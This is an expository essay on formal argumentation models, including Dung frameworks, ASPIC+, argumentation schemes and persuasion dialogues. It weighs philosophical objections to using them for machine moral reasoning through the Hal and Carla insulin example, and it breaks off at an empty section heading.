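# Formal models of argumentation and their adequacy for machine moral reasoning

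## What a formal model of argument is, and what moral argument demands of it

In formal argumentation, a field of artificial intelligence, researchers represent reasoning as arguments that attack and defend one another, and compute which arguments can be accepted. The field grew out of work on reasoning from incomplete or contradictory information, where a conclusion is often defeasible, meaning that it holds unless a good enough counterargument appears. Since the 2000s, researchers have also proposed these models as a way for artificial agents to decide moral questions and justify their decisions, but it is disputed whether the models are fit for this. People's moral arguments depend on context, address an audience and aim at action, and a calculus of attacks seems at first sight unable to represent these features.

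One example illustrates most of what moral argument demands of a formal model. *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, takes it from a debate between the legal theorists Coleman and Christie. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Through no fault of his own, Hal has lost his insulin, and he will die unless he takes some soon. He has no time to buy any, but Carla keeps some in her house, which he has no permission to enter. Taking it may put her life in danger too, though less immediately. Hal can compensate her if he has money, and she can replace the insulin herself if she has money. If neither has any, she may well die. Each knows only their own finances. Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie replied that even a penniless Hal would be justified, since no one should die because of poverty, and concluded that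 Hal cannot be obliged to pay even when he can.

### Arguments and attacks

Most later work builds on the model in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a relation on that set containing the pair (X, Y) when X attacks Y. Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends solely on its relations to other arguments. A framework is therefore a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows, and it doesn't record whether an argument is about mercy or the weather.

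A semantics is a rule that computes from such a graph which arguments a reasoner may accept together. Each set that it returns is an extension. The easiest way to find extensions by hand is to label the arguments, as Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, does, under two constraints:

- An argument is *in* if and only if every argument that attacks it is *out*.
- An argument is *out* if and only if at least one argument that attacks it is *in*.

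Some arguments may end up with neither label. The arguments labelled *in* form the extension.

Three of the thirteen arguments in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's analysis of the insulin case show how this works. Argument A is that Hal should take the insulin, because otherwise he will die. Argument B is that Hal should not take it, because Carla has no money to replace it and will die. Argument C is that Carla does have money. C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the first constraint holds trivially and C is *in*. B has an attacker that is *in*, so B is *out*. The only attacker of A is *out*, so A is *in*. No other labelling satisfies the constraints, and all the standard semantics return the same extension, {A, C}. The literature calls C's effect on A reinstatement, and Dung took the underlying principle from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". C reinstates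 A even though C contains no reason for Hal to do anything.

Now suppose that both have money and the question is who should pay. Argument D is that Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla, so that she keeps her life and her money. Argument E is that Hal should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she lives and Hal keeps his money. D and E attack each other. Labelling D *in* and E *out* satisfies both constraints, and so does the reverse. So does leaving both unlabelled, since neither argument then has an attacker that is *in* or has all its attackers *out*. The grounded semantics makes the set of *in* arguments as small as the constraints allow, and here its extension is empty. The preferred semantics makes that set as large as possible and yields two extensions, {D} and {E}.

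Dung's own definitions give the same results without labels. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members, and a preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. To find the grounded extension of a finite graph, one starts from the empty set, collects every argument that the current set defends, and repeats until nothing changes. On the chain, the first round yields C, the second adds A, and the third changes nothing. On the mutual attack, the first round yields nothing because both arguments have an attacker, so the procedure stops.

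Under preferred semantics, which can give several extensions, an argument is justified if it belongs to all of them, defensible if it belongs to some but not all, and overruled if it belongs to none. Under grounded semantics, which gives a single extension, an argument is justified if it belongs to that extension, overruled if a justified argument attacks it, and defensible otherwise.

The choice of semantics can change the verdict on Hal. Suppose nobody has yet put forward C, so the graph holds only A, B, D and E. D and E attack each other, and each attacks B, because Carla gets new insulin on either plan. B attacks A. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and all four arguments are merely defensible. The preferred extensions are {A, D} and {A, E}. A belongs to both, so under preferred semantics Hal should take the insulin, whoever ought to pay. Prakken (2025),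 in *Computational Argumentation*, discusses graphs of exactly this shape under the name of floating arguments, without calling either result correct. On this view, an argument can be justified in more than one sense, and which sense is best may depend on the application. This is a reasonable position for a logician, but the designer of a moral agent still has to choose a semantics on grounds other than the mathematics.

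### Inside an argument

Dung's definitions take a graph of arguments and attacks as given. Someone must still decide what counts as an argument and why one argument attacks another, which is much of the difficulty in a moral dispute. Models of structured argumentation give an argument premises, inference rules and a conclusion. The main example is ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project (2004–2007). *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014) presents it as a framework for specifying systems, so the user supplies the logical language, the rules and the premises.

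An ASPIC+ argument is usually a tree, with premises at the leaves and a conclusion at the root. The premises are either axioms, which no argument can attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack. The steps from premises to conclusion apply strict or defeasible rules. Under a strict rule, written p → q, anyone who accepts p must accept q. A defeasible rule, written p ⇒ q, creates only a presumption in favour of q.

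Prakken's 2025 course text opens with a dispute that shows why moral argument needs defeasible rules, which allow exceptions. Two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report on a politician's illness. The first argues that it may not, because information about health concerns private life, the politician does not consent, and nobody may publish private information without consent. The second accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion, arguing that the politician is a cabinet minister, the disease might affect the minister's work, and newspapers may publish whatever has public significance. In classical logic, the second speaker would have to reject one of the first speaker's premises, because adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. If the two moral principles are defeasible rules, the second speaker's reply is an ordinary counterargument. Prakken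 grants that in some disputes such a reply reinterprets a premise, but notes that people seldom state a rule with a complete list of its exceptions.

ASPIC+ allows three kinds of attack. Undermining targets an ordinary premise, for example by arguing that the minister did in fact consent. Rebutting targets the conclusion of a defeasible step, as the argument from public significance does. Undercutting targets the step itself, for example by arguing that the privacy principle does not cover people who have already spoken publicly about their illness. This removes one reason against publication but leaves open whether publication is permissible. To make undercutting possible, ASPIC+ gives defeasible rules names in the logical language, so that an argument can conclude "this rule does not apply here". Strict steps cannot be rebutted or undercut, so anyone who rejects their conclusions must attack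 something earlier in the tree.

Not every attack in ASPIC+ succeeds. The user also supplies a preference ordering over arguments, which helps determine which attacks count as defeats. X defeats Y if X undercuts Y, or if X rebuts or undermines Y at some part Y′ and X is not weaker than Y′. Undercutting needs no preference because an undercutter states an exception to the rule it attacks. The defeats then become the arrows in a Dung graph, and a semantics is applied to determine which arguments are acceptable. In the newspaper dispute, the two arguments rebut each other, and with no preference between them each defeats the other. The first speaker then adds that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that in such a case privacy takes priority. If this further argument stands, only the first speaker's original argument defeats the other. The basic version of ASPIC+ takes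 the ordering as given, so arguing about priorities requires an extension. Prakken describes one by Modgil in which arguments can attack attacks.

Modgil and Prakken compare two ways of deriving the ordering of arguments from the strength of their parts. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, while the weakest-link principle compares all the uncertain elements. In their example, somebody snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and people who misbehave may be denied access, but the snorer is a professor, and professors may not be denied access. The rule against misbehaviour is stronger than the rule for professors, while the step from snoring to misbehaviour is the weakest of all. The professor therefore loses access under the last-link principle but keeps it under the weakest-link principle. Modgil and Prakken report a case for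 using the last-link principle when the rules are legal or otherwise normative. They then give an example of exactly the same form about whether a fitness lover born in Scotland likes whisky, where the weakest-link principle gives the more sensible answer. So even when the structure and relative strengths are the same, the appropriate principle depends on whether the arguments concern what is the case or what someone may do.

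### Schemes and critical questions

A modeller who uses defeasible rules to express general patterns of reasoning needs a stock of good rules, and one source is the theory of argumentation schemes. Godden and Walton (2007) describe these schemes as stereotypical patterns of defeasible reasoning that occur in everyday arguments. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to whoever objects. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard challenges the arguer must be able to answer.

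The scheme from good consequences, in Prakken's wording, runs: action A results in P; P is good; therefore, all other things being equal, A should be done. Applied to Hal, it says that taking the insulin will keep him alive, that his staying alive is good, and that he should therefore take it. Three critical questions go with the scheme:

- Does the action really have that result? Perhaps the insulin in Carla's house has spoiled. In ASPIC+ a negative answer undermines the first premise.
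- Does the action also have a bad result? Carla may die. This leads to a rebutting argument, built from the twin scheme for bad consequences.
- Is there another way to bring about the good result? If a neighbour could lend Hal insulin, the step from "good result" to "do it" would fail. Prakken treats this as an undercutter.

The critical questions indicate where an agent should look for counterarguments, but the agent still has to find the answers. If it has not looked, it may find its first argument justified only because the graph contains no reply. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a more detailed scheme for action, which has sixteen critical questions and separates the circumstances, the action, its outcome, the goal and the value that the goal promotes.

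### Context, audience and action

Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow the moral philosopher R. M. Hare in holding that serious moral reasoning concerns what to do in a particular situation. People settle everyday questions by applying principles, but those principles come from earlier reasoning about particular cases. The insulin case supports this, since the reason against taking the insulin is far weaker if Carla can afford more. Context can also change the standard by which people judge an argument, as Stephen Toulmin argued against the logic of the 1950s. A criminal court, for example, requires stronger proof than a civil one. In a formal model, the details of the situation affect which arguments and attacks belong in the graph, and the standard of judgement affects which semantics or proof standard to apply to it.

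Moral argument is also addressed to someone. Van Eemeren and Verheij, in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective*, define argumentation as a communicative and interactional act that aims to resolve a difference of opinion by making a standpoint acceptable to a reasonable judge. It is always part of an explicit or implicit dialogue, and it commits speakers to what they put forward. Speakers also leave premises unstated, and most theorists hold that recovering them requires knowledge of the setting and background as well as logical analysis. A Dung framework does not record who is speaking or to whom. This omission matters partly because a good argument need not compel everyone. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, observes that in practical disagreements it is often impossible to show conclusively that either side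 is wrong, and in such cases the role of argument is to persuade. Bench-Capon's formal models let audiences rank values differently, and they draw on Chaïm Perelman's view that an argument should be measured by whether it persuades its audience.

The third feature is that a moral argument ends in an action. Prakken contrasts two deadlocks about taxation. In the first, lowering taxes would raise productivity and raising taxes would increase equality. If there is no reason to prefer either benefit, an arbitrary choice between the policies is rational. In the second, two experts disagree about whether lower taxes raise productivity, and an arbitrary choice of which expert to believe seems irrational. The graph represents both deadlocks in the same way, as a pair of arguments that attack each other.

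Hal faces both sorts of deadlock. The two plans for who pays, D and E, are a deadlock of the first sort, so he may simply choose one. "Carla has money" and "Carla has no money" are a deadlock of the second sort. Choosing between them would be wishful thinking, yet Hal must act before he can find out which is true. The preferred semantics will show both possibilities, and the grounded semantics will accept neither. As Bench-Capon notes elsewhere, Dung frameworks can identify which points of view are defensible but often give no basis for preferring one of them. A court can sometimes respond to a deadlock by finding that a party has not proved its case. Hal cannot do the same, because doing nothing is also a choice, and he will die if he makes it.

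### Three kinds of adequacy

People who disagree about whether formal models are adequate for moral argument often apply different tests. Van Eemeren and Verheij describe argumentation theory as both an empirical study of how people argue and a critical study of how they should, with the practical aim of providing tools to analyse, evaluate and produce arguments. Three standards for a formal model follow. It is descriptively adequate if it represents how people actually argue. It is normatively adequate if it endorses the conclusions that people ought to accept. It is practically adequate if it serves an agent that must act and justify itself with the information and time available.

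A model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a program concludes that Hal should take the insulin and pay for it. Most people might reach that verdict by different reasoning, so the program would describe their reasoning poorly but might still be right. It could also be right but useless to Hal if it required information he may lack, such as how much money Carla has. Van Eemeren and Verheij point out that when a model sets a standard for good argument, deviations from it in real discussions do not necessarily count against the model.

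The founding works were written for different purposes. Dung's stated goal was a descriptive analysis of human argumentation "in its full generality". Dung accepted that nobody could prove such a theory correct and that only convincing examples could support it. Dung's main examples were earlier logics for defeasible reasoning, the theory of games with many players, and the stable marriage problem. They show that the theory is general, but none of them is a study of people arguing.

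The best-known formal results about ASPIC+ are normative only in a thin sense. Under certain conditions on the rules, axioms and preferences, the conclusions in any extension are consistent with one another and include everything that follows from them by strict rules. These conditions don't exclude immoral premises, so a bigot with consistent premises could meet them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon aim to enable autonomous software agents to reason about what they ought to do. They test that aim on the case of Hal, who cannot tell whether Carla could replace what he takes, and so needs a course of action that he can defend to her whether or not she could.

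## The case that moral argument resists formalisation

Modern scepticism about formalising argument goes back to two books published in 1958, *The Uses of Argument* by Stephen Toulmin and *The New Rhetoric* by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. As van Eemeren and Verheij observe, all three writers stressed the role of values in argument, rejected formal logic as a tool and looked to legal procedure for an alternative. The logic they rejected was deductive, and Dung's frameworks came almost four decades later, so their objections may not apply to models with defeasible rules. Later sceptics have raised objections that do not depend on the logic being deductive.

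### Standards that differ by field

Toulmin begins with a claim that someone challenges, such as that Harry is a British subject. The speaker supports it with data, here that Harry was born in Bermuda. If the challenger then asks how the data support the claim, more facts of the same kind will not help. The speaker needs a warrant, which is a general licence for such steps, in this case that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. If the challenger questions the warrant, the speaker offers backing, here the nationality statutes. The layout also has room for a qualifier, such as "presumably", and for rebuttals, which are circumstances that make an exception to the warrant, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

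Toulmin held that these steps are the same in every field, while the standards for judging them differ. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) explain in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Toulmin's model that the difference comes from the backing. Statutes can back one warrant, census statistics another and a system of biological classification a third. In a few arguments, which Toulmin called analytic, checking the backing involves checking the claim. In all the others, the claim goes beyond the backing, and purely formal criteria cannot settle whether the step is good. Toulmin concluded that validity is "an intra-field, not an inter-field notion", in a passage that Godden (2009) quotes and criticises in *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields*. At first Toulmin left mathematics largely to the formal logicians. In a later talk, *Reasoning in Theory and Practice*, Toulmin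 added that standards of rigour have changed even in mathematics, since proofs that satisfied Theaetetus would not have satisfied Gauss.

Morals was one of the fields Toulmin had in mind. Hal's claim that he may take Carla's insulin rests on the datum that he will otherwise die, and it needs a warrant, perhaps that people may use another's property to save a life. A statute or a census would be the wrong backing for that warrant. If Toulmin is right, nobody can fix in advance a single formal test that separates good arguments from bad in every subject, so a model that applies such a test is not normatively adequate. This rules out deductive validity as the universal standard, along with any defeasible model that judges all fields alike, but a model could still be adequate if its users supply the warrants and standards for each field. AI researchers have adapted Toulmin's layout for decision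 support in law and medicine, and the formalists' reply starts from that work.

A drawback of this argument is that if every standard belongs to some field, nobody can rank one field's standards above another's. Godden asks whether we should be content to say that an astrologer's prophecies rest on astrologically good arguments. Theorists also disagree about whether a field is a subject matter, an academic discipline or a community of arguers. The last reading is the most troubling for ethics, because outsiders could then never fault a community whose standards were cruel.

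Bermejo-Luque, in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, defends Toulmin by distinguishing the force of a word such as "impossible" from the criteria for using it. Calling something impossible rules it out in any field, and only the grounds for doing so vary. Godden answers that the force varies too, since a theoretical physicist may properly consider what is technically impossible. Godden would keep the idea that there are several standards of evidence, drop the idea of fields, and assess warrants by how reliably they lead from true premises to true conclusions. This approach may work for geology, but it works for moral argument only if moral conclusions can be true, which the sceptics dispute among themselves.

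### The audience as judge

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguish demonstration from argumentation. In a demonstration, the conclusion follows from axioms by fixed rules, regardless of who is reading. Argumentation aims to win or strengthen people's adherence to a thesis, and is therefore, "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced". Adherence comes in degrees, and an effective argument raises it far enough to prompt action, or at least a readiness to act. Speakers must therefore start from what their audience already accepts, including its values and how it ranks them. An argument that persuades one group may not persuade another, and nobody can tell whom it will persuade from its premises and conclusion alone.

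On this account, a demagogue who wins over a crowd seems to have argued well. The universal audience is the safeguard against that result. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) recounts the two authors' distinction between persuasive argumentation, which claims validity only for a particular audience, and convincing argumentation, which presumes to gain "the adherence of every rational being". The universal audience consists of all reasonable people as the speaker conceives them. The speaker claims that they ought to agree, without predicting that everyone will. To address this audience, speakers have to give up premises that only their own side accepts. Hal might persuade his friend Carla by appealing to their friendship, but to convince her he would need reasons that a stranger could accept too.

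The safeguard depends on the speaker's idea of who is reasonable. Speakers construct the universal audience from their own experience of other people, and Perelman allowed that they might find it embodied in God, in all competent people, in a single person deliberating, or in an elite. They may also dismiss those who disagree as unreasonable. A cynic who knows that only the present crowd would accept the premises therefore fails the test, but a sincere bigot who imagines a universal audience of like-minded people may pass it. If an arguer is wrong about what is reasonable, even the imagined agreement of every rational being does not make the argument good.

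If the value of an argument lies in its relation to an audience, a model that leaves the audience out can neither describe how people argue nor identify which arguments deserve acceptance. This objection applies to both Dung's abstract frameworks and deductive logic. It applies differently to Bench-Capon's models, which represent an audience by its ranking of values. Such a ranking suits a particular audience better than the universal audience of all rational beings, because each speaker has to construct the universal audience and revise it in response to objections. A single ranking stored to represent that audience would reflect the programmer's own conception of it.

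### Judgement that no set of rules exhausts

Even when the standards and the audience are known, someone has to work out what the argument is. In *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument*, Govier calls interpreting and evaluating arguments an art that practice and rules can improve but no set of rules can completely capture. A version of the essay appeared in a newsletter on computers and philosophy in 1989. Govier concluded that if machines can only apply rules, there are tasks they will never fully accomplish.

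Govier gives a short example: if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are awfully wet; so it has probably been raining. As a deduction this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but as an inference to the best explanation it is reasonable. The reader has to see how the speaker means the premises to support the conclusion before choosing which rules to assess the argument by. Longer passages can also require background knowledge. Many of Govier's students took a description of Spinoza, in a book by the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, for an argument that Spinoza was a philosopher. They understood the sentences but did not know enough about the writer and the subject to see that Hampshire would hardly argue for such a thing.

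Govier's moral examples concern the fallacy of "two wrongs". A professor in France, responding to the charge that philosophy programmes were turning out incompetent graduates, admitted giving credits to idiots but pointed out that there were bigger idiots in the government. A Newfoundlander defended the seal hunt by saying that the approved way of slaughtering pigs is far less humane. Govier finds in both the inference that because people tacitly accept one wrong, nobody should criticise a comparable one. A logician can easily formalise this with variables for the two actions and predicates for "wrong", "accepted" and "comparable", but doing so achieves very little, because someone must still judge whether the seal hunt is comparable to the slaughter of pigs. The principle that one accepted wrong does not excuse another might well have to be an axiom. Govier calls the result "pseudo-precise",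 because the contested judgements remain in definitions and rules, where outsiders have trouble finding them and insiders learn to forget them.

Govier also rejects the common argument that reason can be mechanised because all intelligent activity follows rules that people can state and a machine can then apply. Govier replies that the argument depends on using "rule" in different senses. Strict rules, which have no exceptions, suit a machine, but little intelligent activity outside formal systems consists of following them. General rules, which hold other things being equal, describe intelligent activity much better, but to mechanise one, a programmer would have to list every circumstance in which other things are not equal, and nobody can foresee them all. For example, the law may hold shopkeepers strictly liable for selling adulterated milk, but no court would impose the normal penalty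 on a shopkeeper who had been tied up and hypnotised into adulterating it.

This objection applies mainly to deductive models. A defeasible rule in ASPIC+ does not need a complete list of exceptions, because a later argument can undercut it. However, someone must still recognise that the hypnotised shopkeeper is an exception, and ASPIC+ provides no method for doing so.

Govier takes from Kant and Wittgenstein the more general argument that applying a rule requires seeing that the case falls under it. One and one make two, but one raindrop and another raindrop do not make two raindrops. A further rule might restrict arithmetic to discrete things, but then someone has to decide whether raindrops are discrete. The series of rules has to end in something other than a rule. Kant called this "mother-wit", while Wittgenstein appealed to custom and training. If this is right, no formal model is a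 complete account of reasoning. This would not mean that only a human being can supply what is missing. Govier quotes Douglas Hofstadter's answer that brains and computers are both physical things that run without being told how to run.

In a later preface, Govier says that her claim that there are no strict rules for interpreting discourse now seems over-confident. She allows that programmers might be able to code the cues that human readers use, though she still doubts it. She also notes that machine translation now exists, although her original essay described it as stalled for lack of background knowledge. Modern translation systems learn from examples, without anyone writing out that knowledge as rules. Their success is evidence that machines can interpret ordinary language, but not that anyone can reduce interpretation to a complete set of stated rules. The second point matters more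 for formal argumentation, where someone still has to supply the arguments and attacks.

Govier grants that formal analysis can sometimes establish whether an inference is deductively valid, once someone has interpreted the argument. Her case therefore applies mainly to descriptive adequacy, and to the practical adequacy of a formal model that has to be used on its own.

### Good reasons on both sides

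Kock (2017), in *Deliberative Rhetoric*, objects that theorists of argument have confused reasoning about what is true with reasoning about what to do. No argument against Pythagoras' theorem has any weight, because the theorem follows from the axioms. Scientists may have real evidence for and against the Big Bang, but the two sides cannot both be right, and the evidence makes one answer more or less probable. Kock holds that disputes over whether to have lower taxes or more welfare programmes are different, because there is no truth about the correct level of taxation. The two sides disagree about how they want the world to be, and each may admit that the other has good reasons while giving those reasons less weight.

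Kock argues from this that deduction cannot settle practical matters. There are normally reasons of some weight both for and against anything people consider doing. If one set of reasons entailed the decision, as axioms entail a theorem, no reason against it could have any weight. So no set of reasons entails a decision, and people have to weigh the reasons on both sides.

Weighing reasons has no authoritative result either. A reason's weight differs from person to person, depends on the other reasons in play, and may shift with experience or with something an opponent says. Many reasons also belong to different dimensions and have no common unit, which philosophers call incommensurability. People can therefore deliberate well and still disagree, and the reasons against a decision remain good after it is made.

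Kock's argument against deduction is weaker than it looks. Suppose Hal accepts that his life outweighs Carla's right to her property, and that people should do whatever the weightier reasons support. It follows deductively that he should take the insulin, yet her right still counts against taking it. Premises can therefore entail a verdict without cancelling the opposing reasons. Kock's case depends mainly on the claim that no fact settles which reasons outweigh which. A moral realist, who believes that moral questions have true answers, would reject that claim. The level of taxation is a favourable example for Kock, but whether Hal may endanger Carla's life much less obviously depends on what anybody wants.

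Kock's point about the losing side is also a problem for defeasible models, not only deductive ones. A semantics that returns several extensions can keep both sides' arguments available before the decision. But if a preference for life over property lets the argument for saving Hal defeat the argument from Carla's property, her argument is labelled *out*, just as if it rested on a false premise. If Hal owes Carla compensation, as Coleman thought, a natural explanation is that her claim still has weight after he has acted. A model that assigns each argument a degree of strength could preserve some of this weight, but if it puts all reasons on one scale, its designer has assumed the common unit whose existence Kock denies.

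Kock therefore rejects the normative adequacy of any model, deductive or not, that claims to find the one decision everybody ought to accept. The objection is much weaker against practical adequacy, because an agent could still use a formal model to set out the reasons on each side before choosing.

### Attitudes that are not propositions

A person can accept the conclusion of a moral argument without acting on it. *Moral Argumentation From A Rhetorical Point Of View* (2010), a conference paper, traces this to the nature of practical attitudes. People's willingness to act depends on dispositions that are habitual, embodied and emotional, and that do not take the form of sentences. Since moral argument is meant to influence these dispositions, it must do more than prove that a belief is justified.

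The paper argues against cognitivism, the view that moral claims have a content which every rational person could accept as a general norm. The main examples of this view come from the Kantian tradition and the discourse ethics of Jürgen Habermas. The paper concedes that cognitivism is very attractive in a plural society, where people hold many ideas of the good life and it seems fair to settle their conflicts from a standpoint that belongs to none of them. But the conflicts arise because people see situations differently, and nobody acquires a way of seeing by deduction. The paper draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who sums up moral education in the words "See it like this!" The teacher places cases side by side and chooses descriptions and emphases with care, but the pupil may still not see the point. The paper also takes from Charles Taylor the idea that attitudes are often confused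 or half-formed until someone articulates them, and that articulating them helps to shape them. On this view, speakers do not have ready-made principles to use as premises in an argument.

Suppose Carla comes home and finds that Hal has taken her insulin. He can show her that he acted on a principle she accepts, and she may agree but still see only a burglary. If he tells her what the hour before he took it was like, she may begin to see it as a rescue. A formalist could add the details of his story as further premises, but Carla may have known all of them already, so adding them may not explain why she now sees the act differently.

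The paper argues, without rejecting logic, that the same utterance can be both a normative claim, open to criticism, and an expression of the speaker's perspective. People in a moral conflict tend to hear their own statements as claims about what is right and their opponents' statements as mere perspectives. Theorists who exclude expressive speech from moral argument therefore leave out the perspectives that the conflict is about.

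If this is correct, every model whose units are propositions gives an incomplete description of moral argument, whether its rules are strict or defeasible. A node in one of Dung's graphs can stand for anything, including a story, but the label *in* does not explain how the story changed Carla's mind. The objection has little bearing on how a program decides if the program acts directly on its own output, because it has no reluctance to overcome. It matters a good deal if the program must also justify its decisions to people. The argument is weaker as an attack on normative adequacy, because a description vivid enough to move Carla could also mislead her, and someone would still have to assess whether it had.

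### Who gets to take part

Even if engineers could answer all these objections, there might be reasons not to hand moral argument over to formal systems. *On formal ethics versus inclusive moral deliberation* (Herzog, 2021, *AI and Ethics*) warns that formalising ethics may create unjustified imbalances of power. It disadvantages people who have not mastered the formalism and those who have no say in how others use it. The warning applies to ethical software, whether programmers write its principles by hand or train it on data, and to attempts to make moral argument rigorous with logic.

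Herzog argues that a society makes moral progress when its members come to understand why something is right, not just that it is, by deliberating with one another. Following Habermas, Herzog holds that everyone affected should ideally take part on equal terms, be able to empathise with the others, and argue openly, without anyone's power deciding the outcome. Formal notation makes it harder for most people to take part. Proponents of formal ethics often treat emotion as a source of error, which leaves little room for empathy. Companies may also keep the details secret.

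Herzog's main example is self-driving cars. Tesla could change the behaviour of more than a million cars almost simultaneously with one software update, so any moral assumptions in the code, and any limits of the formalism behind it, would spread across the roads before the public had debated them. Herzog also discusses an artificial moral adviser, proposed by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu, which would apply users' own moral standards to work out what they should do. Herzog objects that people who simply follow such advice get no practice in moral reasoning, much as passengers who read magazines in a self-driving car do not improve their sense of direction.

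These objections apply to every formal model, deductive or not. They concern practical adequacy, because a machine that must justify itself to people has to give them reasons they can examine and contest. The force of the objections depends on who controls the model and who can read it. Herzog concedes that formal ethics did not create the technology industry's power, and that academic philosophy can also shut people out. A public argument graph written in plain words would be easier to challenge than a trade secret. Herzog accepts formal methods for helping people to deliberate, training them in ethical reflection, and carrying out a moral consensus that they remain free to reopen.

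## The reply that context, procedure and audience can be formalised

Toulmin and Perelman objected to a logic in which conclusions follow from fixed premises regardless of who is arguing or in what context. Prakken accepts that arguments outside mathematics may have to be judged in their context and by a procedure, but holds that formal methods can still apply to them. He proposes using two formal models together. A logic of argument determines which arguments are acceptable given a body of information, and a dialogue system regulates how people with different information bring it into a discussion.

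### From a logic to a dialogue

Logicians already describe some semantics as games. In one game for grounded semantics, a proponent puts forward an argument, then an opponent and the proponent take turns defeating each other's last argument. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and may only reply with arguments that the opponent's last argument does not defeat in return. A player with no move left loses. In the simplest insulin graph, the proponent opens with A (Hal should take the insulin), the opponent answers with B (Carla has no money and will die), and the proponent replies with C (she does have money). The opponent has no reply and loses. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its proponent can win whatever the opponent does.

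This is not yet a dialogue, as Prakken (2011), in *An overview of formal models of argumentation and their application in philosophy*, points out. Both players draw on one fixed graph, whereas real speakers know different things and learn from one another. The players can also do nothing except state arguments, while real speakers ask questions, concede points and take claims back. A dialogue system for persuasion therefore adds a communication language, which consists of the moves that speakers can make. Prakken's course text lists the usual ones:

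| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim φ | Adds φ | Ask why φ, claim the opposite, or concede φ |
| Ask why φ | None | Give reasons for φ, or retract φ |
| Argue φ since S | Adds the reasons S and, in some systems, φ | Ask why or concede one of the reasons, or give a counterargument |
| Concede φ | Adds φ | None |
| Retract φ | Removes φ | None |

Commitments are positions that a speaker has publicly taken, which may differ from what the speaker believes. A defendant may be committed to his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. Some systems require speakers to keep their commitments consistent, or to support any commitment that someone challenges. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), also let speakers leave premises out. Someone who argues that Hal may take the insulin because he will otherwise die is then committed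 to the unstated premise "if he will otherwise die, he may take it", which gives the listener a specific claim to question.

The protocol specifies which moves are legal at each stage, whose turn it is and when the dialogue ends. In the simplest persuasion dialogues, the proponent wins when the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it.

### Paul and Olga

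Prakken illustrates the combination with two speakers who share three defeasible rules: p ⇒ q, r ⇒ p and s ⇒ ¬r. Paul believes r, Olga believes s, and all their arguments are equally strong. The letters are abstract, but they can be interpreted using the insulin case. Let q be that Hal may take the insulin, p that Carla will come to no harm, r that she has money, and s that she has just lost her job.

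Paul wants to persuade Olga of q. He has an argument that runs from r through p to q, but every premise he states gives her something to attack, so he opens with only the last step, q since p. Olga asks why p. The protocol requires Paul to give a ground or retract, and he answers that p since r. Olga knows something about r, though not about the other premises, and she replies that ¬r since s. Paul has no answer, so he retracts r and then q.

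The speakers can use the logic privately to work out what to say, and an observer can apply it at each stage to everything said so far. After Paul's first move, nothing attacks his argument, so q is justified. Prakken describes q as overruled after Olga's counterargument. But when the arguments are equally strong, Paul's premise r and Olga's argument for ¬r defeat each other, so by the definitions q is only defensible. Either way, q is no longer justified, and Paul has failed to establish it. Once he retracts r, he has no remaining support for q.

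Suppose instead that Olga were a trusting person who conceded whatever she could not argue against. She has no argument against p, so she would have conceded both p and q after Paul's first move, although what the two of them know between them does not justify q. To describe such failures, Prakken defines three properties of a protocol:

- It is sound if, whenever the speakers end by accepting a statement, their joint knowledge justifies it.
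- It is weakly complete if, whenever their joint knowledge justifies a statement, at least one legal dialogue ends with its acceptance.
- It is strongly complete if, whenever their joint knowledge justifies a statement, every legal dialogue ends with its acceptance.

A designer can restrict these properties to certain kinds of speaker. For example, a protocol might be sound only for speakers who are honest and not too trusting.

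Published protocols can fail the test. Prakken's course text examines one by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in which listeners reason from their own beliefs and the other speaker's commitments. White believes q and "q implies p", while Black believes ¬q. White claims p. Black can now use White's commitment to p as an argument for p and has no argument for ¬p, so Black must concede. White wins just by making the claim, even though Black believes ¬q, which defeats White's only real argument for p.

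Soundness is a weak standard for a moral dialogue, because the outcome is judged only against what the speakers know. Carla knows how much money she has, but she takes no part in Paul and Olga's conversation, so even under a sound protocol they could agree on a conclusion that she would refute in one sentence. Two speakers who share a cruel principle could also agree to act on it, and their dialogue would still be sound.

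### Where context comes in

On this account, the verdict on an argument can depend on its context in four separate ways:

- Different fields accept different argumentation schemes. Mathematicians accept only deductive arguments, while lawyers and doctors also use defeasible ones.
- The semantics can be more or less strict. A defensible conclusion may be good enough for choosing between two policies, but not for deciding which of two experts to believe.
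- The protocol can vary. A business meeting that must reach a decision may allow only one reply to each move, so that speakers have to choose their best, while an academic debate can let them try again.
- Listeners differ. Each compares a new argument with the arguments that he or she can already construct. A credulous listener accepts any statement for which there is some argument, and a sceptical one accepts only statements with a justified argument.

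This is a good answer to the charge that a formal model must apply one standard everywhere, but a less complete answer to Perelman. Prakken regards models of listeners as a formal account of Perelman's rhetoric, but calls the work preliminary. Such models can represent what a particular audience accepts, but they do not settle whom a speaker ought to count as reasonable, which was the difficulty with the universal audience.

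### Critical questions as attacks

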